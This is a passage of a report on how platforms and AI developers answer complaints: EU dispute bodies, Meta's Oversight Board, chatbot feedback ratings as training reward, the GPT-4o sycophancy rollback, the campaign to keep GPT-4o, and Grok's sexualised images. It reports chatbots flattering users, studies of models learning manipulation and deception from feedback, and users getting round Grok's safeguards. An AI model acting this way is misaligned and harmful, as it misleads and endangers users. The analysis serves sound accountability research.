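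The difference between Facebook and TikTok on removed posts could easily be due to chance, because TikTok had only 83 such cases. Instagram's worse record on posts left up is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect which posts people chose to dispute.

### Whether platforms follow the rulings

Platforms must engage with outside bodies in good faith, but they can reject the rulings. Experts and policymakers had feared that binding rulings would hand the work of courts to private bodies (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*).

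Evidence on whether platforms comply with rulings is patchy, and in some groups of cases compliance is poor. Three organisations that monitor hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora brought more than 1,000 disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content. The centre ruled against the platforms in 68% of them, but knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted. In the rest, platforms rejected the ruling or did not reply.

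The centre also ruled against TikTok over a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026. TikTok did carry out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended over alleged hate speech. This case and that of the Czech photograph show that rulings can work, but not how often they do.

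The DSA already requires platforms to publish the share of outside rulings they implement. If they all did so in a consistent form, the centre would not have to piece together compliance from individual cases. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, says that the system works but needs clearer law and better cooperation. It lists five problem areas: implementation, eligibility, the exchange of information, fees, and how platforms tell users about the outside bodies.

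### Whether reversals change the software

Moderation software typically includes a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above some threshold and may send borderline ones to a person. When a reviewer reverses a removal, the platform gains an example of a mistake. It can use many such examples to retrain the classifier, raise the threshold or add an exception. It can also restore the post without changing the software.

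Retraining on appeals alone would bring its own bias, because the examples would come only from people who appealed. It would also miss harmful posts that the software failed to catch. The Slovak organisation digiQ found many hateful posts in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all, and the centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. A pattern like this, unlike any single dispute, is a good reason to test how well a classifier handles Slovak.

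The clearest evidence of what happens inside a platform comes from the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and pays for through a trust. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software removes new posts that match them. Meta wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man to one of these banks. After the software removed their copies, 215 people appealed, and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank, where the software could go on removing copies, until one of the cases reached the Board. In its 2022 ruling, the Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked content that leads to many successful appeals.

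Another of the Board's cases led to a change in Meta's classifiers. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, even though Meta's rules allowed them in such posts. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, much as the Australian government had done with Madeleine Masterton's debt. The Board ruled anyway and recommended better detection of text in images to help the software recognise posts about breast cancer. Meta improved its classifiers and later reported that, in a single month of 2023, the changes had sent a few thousand posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. This is good evidence that a single case can change a system, though the figure comes from Meta and does not show how many of those posts stayed online.

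Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations. By the end of 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters as implemented or in progress. That count includes partial changes, so the share Meta has fully carried out is lower. The Board takes only a few dozen cases a year, so it never reviews the cases of most users who lose an appeal.

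### The case for a public register

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule changes. Platforms and other organisations that use AI would also periodically review recurring complaints and explain how appeals had changed their policies. Abiri argues that people will otherwise come to see an appeals process as a performance. Organisations can gain respect by displaying procedures that change little in practice. Abiri also wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the records they need, access that outside bodies in the EU often lack.

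This argument is mainly about whether people accept a company's authority. A register could make them more accepting without improving the software. The Colombian cartoon provides a more practical reason for a register. If Meta had published appeal outcomes by image, outsiders could have noticed that almost every appeal over the cartoon was succeeding, without needing the Board to choose the case.

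An EU database records why platforms restricted each post, but not whether the user appealed or won. Each entry has an identifier, so platforms could add the outcome of any appeal later and note whether they had changed a rule or classifier as a result. Detailed descriptions of classifier changes would help spammers avoid detection, but platforms could reduce that risk by publishing only the date and purpose of each change.

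Platforms object to the cost of outside appeals. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from the perspective of an industry group, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, point out that all eleven outside bodies are free to users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The act lets these bodies charge users a small fee, but users choose which body to use, so one that charges risks losing cases to the others. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality.

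An experiment by the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec influenced the law. In 2018 and 2019 they recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and gave players access to an outside dispute process. Providers made more accurate decisions when this process was available. But the rulings in the game were binding, and complainants paid a significant fee, which they got back if they won. The current system has neither feature, so the experiment is weak evidence that the system will make platforms more accurate. A provider that pays the same whether it wins or loses also has less financial reason to get its decisions right.

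Appeals Centre Europe's figures partly support the complaint about volume, since more than half of the disputes it received in the year to September 2026 were ineligible. But platforms lost 74% of the cases in which reviewers saw the content, which suggests that many eligible complaints have merit. A user fee would probably deter some users who would have won. Platforms can also avoid some disputes by conceding early, and the centre now lets users give them the chance to reverse a decision when it first contacts them.

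The number of complaints is a more serious objection to careful review inside the companies. Having a person spend two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's count would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 1,700 people working full time for six months. That would be expensive but feasible for companies as large as Google, Meta and TikTok's owner. A register would need far less labour, because platforms already record the outcomes to count them. Working out which changes resulted from appeals would take more effort, but a company that cannot do this cannot reliably tell whether it learns from its mistakes.

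On 4 December 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence to help it evaluate the Digital Services Act (DSA), in a review that will cover internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

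## Feedback buttons in chatbots and the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A person who presses thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer can expect neither a statement of reasons nor an appeal, unlike the Czech photographer whose picture Facebook removed. But developers count these ratings when they decide whether to release a new version of a model, and sometimes they train the next version on them. In April 2025, relying on these ratings helped make ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing an update three days after finishing its release.

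### What happens after a click

When a user presses thumbs-down on a chatbot's wrong answer, the developer receives the conversation as well as the rating. OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves chats, the feedback also includes the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation for up to five years, but removes the link to the user's identity and does not combine it with the user's other chats.

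These terms may well put some people off. For example, a woman who wants to object to bad advice about her depression has to hand over that conversation. Companies have a similar worry about their employees sharing chats. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but it may train on those that employees rate, so it lets the customer switch the feedback buttons off.

A user who gives feedback can usually add a reason. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives "Offensive / Unsafe" as an example. ChatGPT users also click thumbs-down to report what OpenAI calls a "Safety or Legal concern", so they use the same button to complain about dull prose and dangerous advice. Staff may respond to a report by adding a filter, for instance to stop ChatGPT from using an unreliable website.

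Most clicks on feedback buttons have an effect only when combined with many others. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. It has also used ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI discloses more about these steps than the other two companies, mainly because it had to explain what went wrong in April 2025.

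| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, up to 5 years | Conversation and attached content, up to 3 years |
| Human review | Possible for reported content | Not described | By specially trained teams |
| Product metrics | Totals of thumbs up and down | May analyse how well its services work | May use feedback to improve its products |
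| Comparison tests | Ratings of new and existing versions | Not described | Not described |
| Training | Thumbs used as a reward signal | Permitted, method not described | Permitted, method not described |
| Reply to the user | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The man who got a wrong answer about his deposit will therefore probably never hear back. If the chatbot had made false statements about him personally, data protection laws such as the GDPR might entitle him to a correction. Gemini has a separate menu option for requesting one.

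### How few people press the buttons

In spring 2025, 372 software developers at Google held about 6,300 conversations with an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6% (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). But the ratings came from about 120 conversations, so as many as a third of the developers may have used the buttons at least once. The sample excluded people who had made ten requests or fewer, who may behave differently.

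Authors who uploaded their papers to a public AI reviewing tool were somewhat more willing to vote. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 690 votes on 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. These users marked almost twice as many comments, 4.9%, as resolved. They may have used that button more because it helps them keep track of their revisions.

Ratings can have a large influence even when users rate few answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each of them received ten answers a week and rated 0.6% of them, OpenAI would collect 30 million ratings a week. A bigger problem is that neither the users who rate answers nor the answers they rate are a random sample. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The hearts are concentrated in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often give one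 to end a conversation warmly.

A thumbs-down does not always mean the answer was bad. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI model to classify the likely reasons for 283 downvotes on a tool's comments on papers. Most of the comments were unhelpful, including 109 that objected to something that wasn't a problem. But 63 (22%) were correct, if sometimes minor, criticisms that the paper's author apparently did not accept. If the developers rewarded the tool for avoiding downvotes, it would learn to make fewer mistakes but also to withhold some valid criticism.

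### Why people stay silent, and what their words add

Rating an answer interrupts the user's work for no obvious benefit, and it can be hard to work out how to do it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 AI products together with eBay and found feedback tools that were hard to locate, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users might gain. It found no official standards for designing them.

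Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot gets something wrong. Their definition of feedback includes typed corrections. Four of the five inexperienced users did not know that they could give feedback at all. The experienced ones knew, but often found it easier to ask again, start a new chat or do the job themselves. The researchers group the obstacles into four barriers:

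- the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up on steering it back;
- checking whether an answer is true takes too much effort;
- the user senses that something is wrong but cannot put it into words; and
- the user gives too little detail for the chatbot to act on.

In a second study with 20 people, the researchers added aids to the chat interface that addressed these barriers. Participants gave more and better feedback than they did in ordinary ChatGPT. This suggests that the low figures partly reflect poor design.

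People who ignore the buttons sometimes reveal their opinion in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect approval or annoyance in the developers' follow-up prompts. They found one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The method is rough, since the model's labels matched those of human readers in only 75% of the cases they checked.

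The messages can also contain information that a model would not infer on its own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to improve 1,000 answers to which real users had objected, once with the user's objection and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

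These gains partly result from the test's design, because an AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the judge on the real conversations. They agreed with it much more in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers and generated the objections artificially. In that experiment, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

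The researchers then took the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which of the two answers was better overall. The judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Developers who use AI judges to choose between versions of a model may therefore discard fixes that users asked for.

A thumbs-down is much less informative than a typed objection. The developer could learn from it that something was wrong with the answer about the deposit, but not that the chatbot had given the deadline for a different country.

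### How ratings become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned the hearts into a training signal. The researchers labelled each chatbot answer 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not, so a thumbs-down counted the same as no reaction. Hearts were so rare that the researchers increased the share of hearted answers in the training data to 10%. They then trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts how likely an answer is to receive a heart. It can score any answer, including those no user has seen, so a small number of ratings can affect everything the chatbot writes.

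Meta combined this approval score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which it had trained on the judgements of paid experts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers compared versions of the chatbot with approval weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

A made-up example with these weights shows how approval can change which answer scores higher. A user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer points out that the friend has no budget, while the other calls the plan inspired and tells the user to invest.

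| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Total without approval | Total with approval at 0.1 | Total with approval at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Without approval, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83, which is 0.10 more than the flattering answer. The flattering answer's approval score is 0.4 higher, so its total is higher if approval has a weight of more than 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25. Adding approval at 0.3 leaves the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 but raises the total weight to 1.3, so helpfulness falls from 70% of the total to 54%.

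Meta's actual method applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding up all three for every answer. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one, however small its lead.

The researchers tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version without an approval score, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers gave approval too much weight, the chatbot kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without making the answers better. The approval score also penalised some justified refusals, because users seldom give them hearts.

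### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for most users, and OpenAI had updated it several times since its launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update combined changes to how the model used feedback, remembered users and drew on recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

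Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, especially for people who use ChatGPT for personal advice or become emotionally dependent on it.

Before the release, the model did well on standard benchmarks, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and released the update.

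The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, and then used ratings to help judge whether the training had worked. A more flattering model would do well in both the training and the test. In the evaluation process, only the expert testers noticed the problem, and they had no score to support their concern.

### Complaints, monitoring and the rollback

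OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored how people were using it over the following two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce its worst behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

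Earlier ratings from the feedback buttons had helped cause the fault. Public complaints exposed it after the release, when many people described the model as sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" and also credited its own monitoring of usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". That feedback may have included thumbs ratings, so the buttons could have helped reveal the fault as well. OpenAI has not said what the ratings showed that weekend, or whether staff would have acted as quickly without the public criticism.

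The link between the reaction and the rollback is still strong compared with the other cases. Only three days passed between the start of the release and the first fix, and OpenAI gave the model's behaviour as its reason. OpenAI is very unlikely to have already been planning to withdraw an update it had just released to everyone. It also had a workable alternative ready, as was the case with England's A-level grades.

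The rollback changed the system for every user but gave no remedy to individuals. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions contacting people who might have acted on the model's advice that weekend. The previous version may also have been sycophantic, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. But many users were fond of GPT-4o, and some later campaigned to keep it.

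The evidence on what caused the fault is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that ratings had "likely" amplified the problem. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then, at most three days later, attributed the fault to several changes. The company could have tested its explanation by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions, but it has not published such a test.

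### Do people reward flattery?

Independent research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which appeared five months before the update, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models began encouraging users' self-destructive tendencies or steering users away from actions that would lead to a bad rating. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but they also like flattery. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic chatbot about 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and considered it more moral.

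*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined what real users of the company's chatbot Claude reward with a thumbs-up. The researchers searched for conversations that could disempower users, which they define as leading them to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that her partner is a narcissist and write the message that ends the relationship. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

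The researchers used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

The results were mixed where there were signs that harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, still gave more positive ratings than average. Users who had adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its advice against their own values gave far fewer. This second result is less surprising because the software often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, such as writing "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. It still suggests that ratings can reveal harm once people have noticed it, whereas a person who has come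 to believe something false does not know that there is anything to complain about.

The study cannot show that users liked these conversations because they were disempowering. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't. The pattern did hold across different subjects, though, so it is not simply a result of people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

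Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, had it write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little. A broader reward signal therefore seems to avoid the bias in the raw ratings, at least on these artificial prompts, but it does not make disempowering answers much less common.

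### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and explain even small updates and their known limitations. It planned to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training and to offer users a choice of personalities.

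OpenAI had completed the rollback by 2 May 2025. That August it published sycophancy test results in its safety documentation for GPT-5 and added a choice of personalities to ChatGPT. So at least two of the promises led to something outsiders could see. The test results show that OpenAI measures sycophancy, but they don't show that a bad result would stop a release.

That promise is the most important and the hardest to check. Good evidence would be an account of a release that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked the model's behaviour, even though users in the A/B test liked it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much long-term satisfaction now counts, because they do not know how the company weights its reward signals.

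OpenAI did not promise to stop training on feedback, and in August 2026 it still stated on its help page that it might train on any conversation users rated. Ratings would probably be a safer signal if the company also asked some users about the same answer a month later. By then the man who asked about his friend's restaurant might know whether the advice was good. Asking again would not help with people who never discover that a chatbot misled them, so developers would still need expert testers and the authority to act on the testers' doubts.

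## Public campaigns: keeping GPT-4o and stopping Grok's sexualised images

A little over three months after OpenAI rolled back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it removed the model from ChatGPT, and many users demanded it back. In January 2026 a campaign began against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into his social network X, because people were using it to edit photographs of real women and children to undress them.

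Many of GPT-4o's supporters paid for it, so they could threaten to cancel their subscriptions. A woman whose photo a stranger had altered with Grok might never have used Grok or had a subscription to cancel. She could report the image to X, but otherwise she depended on regulators, courts or a public outcry to stop it from happening again.

### How users got GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users then filled a Reddit question-and-answer session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with complaints that the new model was worse. Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, and said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep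 it. The model was back within days. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, calls this the only time the campaign has won.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had told it they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. These complaints almost certainly caused the reversal, because OpenAI gave them as its reason for changing a decision it had made only days earlier.

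It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was more worried about its reputation or its revenue. Only paying users got the model back, which fits a concern about cancelled subscriptions. But keeping an extra model running costs money, so OpenAI might have limited it to subscribers even if it was worried only about bad publicity. Restoring the model was fairly easy because OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to developers through its API, the interface they use to build models into their own software.

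### The dispute over switched conversations

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users noticed that another model was answering when they discussed their feelings with GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models during a conversation.

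A new petition demanded that OpenAI stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. OpenAI defended switching models as a safety measure and continued to do it. A more cautious model may well be better for someone in a crisis, but subscribers who chose GPT-4o can reasonably expect to know when another model is replying. A clear notice at every switch would have addressed much of the objection without removing the safeguard.

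### Retirement and the 0.1% figure

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the qualities users had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used.

Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000, about 20 times as many as signed the main petition to keep the model. The campaigners also objected that free users could not select GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT kept moving subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. If OpenAI counted all users and one in twenty of them paid, 0.1% of the total would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Even 2% is low, though, and a company can fairly consider that when deciding whether to maintain a product.

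The campaign carried on after the retirement, but its demands became more modest.

| Start | Demand | Known support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API | 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026 | Restored to subscribers in August 2025, retired from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| September 2025 | Stop switching chats to other models | A separate petition | OpenAI continued |
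| February 2026 | Release the model for non-commercial research | 472 signatures by 11 October 2026 | No release |
| July 2026 | Release the March 2025 version for anyone to use, or at least promise not to delete it | A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group | No response |

About thirty supporters also held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes.

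The last demand in the table would require little of OpenAI. In November 2025 its competitor Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released publicly. A retired model could therefore return, although the promise does not oblige Anthropic to publish the weights or keep the models running.

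*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model. GPT-4o remained available to developers, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining fixed version dates from November 2024, as Wu points out, so it lacks later changes that many supporters had got used to. This helps explain why the coalition asked for the March 2025 version.

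### Attachment, work and safety

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign and finds signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built GPT-4o into their work and spent a long time learning its quirks. One called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many people simply objected to losing the choice. 量子位 mentions a Forbes report on autistic users who relied on the model to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

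Wu used an AI model to classify a much larger set of 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides pleas to keep the model, these included complaints about changes in its behaviour and about how OpenAI managed its replacement. Wu concludes that a newer version may not be an adequate substitute for long-term users of the old one. Since people who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support it, neither study can show how common these views were among all GPT-4o users.

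OpenAI had a safety argument against GPT-4o, and listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over it. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon, but later deleted the post.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, did not support users' claims that the newer models had lost their empathy. It suggests that the campaign to keep GPT-4o expressed grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new models could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

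Grief cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly three-quarters of the posts in the smaller study showed no sign of a relationship with the model. A company could also use the argument to dismiss any objection from people who are fond of its product. But the warning is partly right, because users' affection is weak evidence that a model is good for them, as the April 2025 update showed.

### What moved OpenAI in February 2026

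OpenAI did not mention safety or lawsuits in its retirement notice. Families had been suing the company since August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. A company facing such lawsuits has good reason to retire the model, and also a reason not to cite them as its motive.

Low usage is still a plausible explanation. Altman had said in August 2025, before the seven lawsuits, that the decision would depend on usage. OpenAI also kept offering GPT-4o to developers, which it probably would not have done if it considered the model too dangerous for anyone. The order of events fits either explanation, or both. OpenAI's internal messages might show why it made the decision, if the families' lawyers obtain them.

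The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a friendly tone or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Outsiders can see these settings, but must rely on OpenAI's account of how the feedback influenced the models.

### The petition over ChatGPT's Standard voice

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep Standard voice alongside the newer Live Voice. The petition was still open in early December, before the retirement date.

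The petition's organiser, a business owner who founded a Reddit community of more than 1,100 supporters, argues that Standard voice gives more detailed answers and does not interrupt. The organiser also warns that annoyed subscribers may influence much larger purchases by their employers.

Supporters are told not to focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner, claim that they cannot cope without a particular voice, or threaten self-harm, because OpenAI might then treat the matter as a safety problem. They are told to write about work, accessibility and their subscriptions instead. This advice is probably good tactically after the GPT-4o campaign, but it makes the comments less reliable as evidence. OpenAI cannot learn from them how many users depend on the voice emotionally, which it would need to know to withdraw the voice with care.

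### Grok's images and X's restrictions

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to change the picture. Many told it to remove people's clothes or put them in sexual poses, and some of the people pictured were children. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites researchers who found that Grok produced thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

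X first put the responsibility on its users, saying in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then changed Grok twice in about a week.

| Date in 2026 | Regulators | X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January | |
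| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | Replies to Ofcom; limits Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | Says Grok can no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act | |
| 3 February | The ICO opens an investigation into X and xAI | |
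| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content | Has tightened its age checks for pornography |

The first restriction relied on X being able to identify subscribers who broke the law, since it holds their names and card details. But subscribers could still make the sexualised images that had caused the outcry. Non-paying users reported that they could still make sexualised images of women and children in the separate Grok app, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*. Victims and lawmakers called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

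The second restriction addressed the images themselves. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that X also blocked some functions in countries where the content was illegal.

### Whether the restrictions worked

TechSpot (2026) reported that people soon found simple ways around the second restriction. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. These findings show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how much less often Grok produced such images than in early January.

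Ofcom planned its own tests for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). It could also demand X's internal records, which might show more accurately than any outside test how many images Grok had produced.

Outsiders can hardly test whether Grok still produces sexual images of children, the worst part of the problem. Possessing such images is illegal in the UK even if software made them, so a journalist who showed that Grok still produced them would be committing a crime. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence there to create intimate images of adults without their consent, or to ask for them. Testers can avoid this offence by using photos of colleagues who have agreed to take part, while telling Grok that the colleagues have not consented.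 For images of children, the public has to rely on the companies and on authorities with special powers.

### What moved X

X acted on the day of Ofcom's first deadline and again two days after the formal investigation began. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). Liz Kendall, the UK technology minister, credited the Online Safety Act with giving the government the tools to hold X to account.

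The dates alone do not prove that Ofcom's deadline made the company act. At the time, the press was publishing new examples, victims were speaking out, and the UK was considering a ban on X while other countries investigated, according to TechSpot (2026). Any of these could have led to the change without the deadline. Revenue probably mattered less, or even discouraged change at first, because the first restriction gave people a reason to subscribe by putting a free feature behind a subscription.

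The country-by-country blocking is better evidence that the law mattered. Bad publicity spreads across borders, so a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to block a function just where it is illegal. The blocking does not show which country's law, or which regulator, had the most influence. It also does not explain the ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, which X said applied to all users.

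A less publicised change shows Ofcom's influence more clearly. While examining X, Ofcom found that users whose age had not been verified could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, so the outcry over the images is unlikely to explain the fix. X also benefited from the fix, because Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation into children's access to pornography.

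By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law over the images. Its investigation therefore seems to have influenced X through the threat of a penalty. Such a threat can work quickly when a company believes it, but a company that expects a long investigation may make a partial change and wait.

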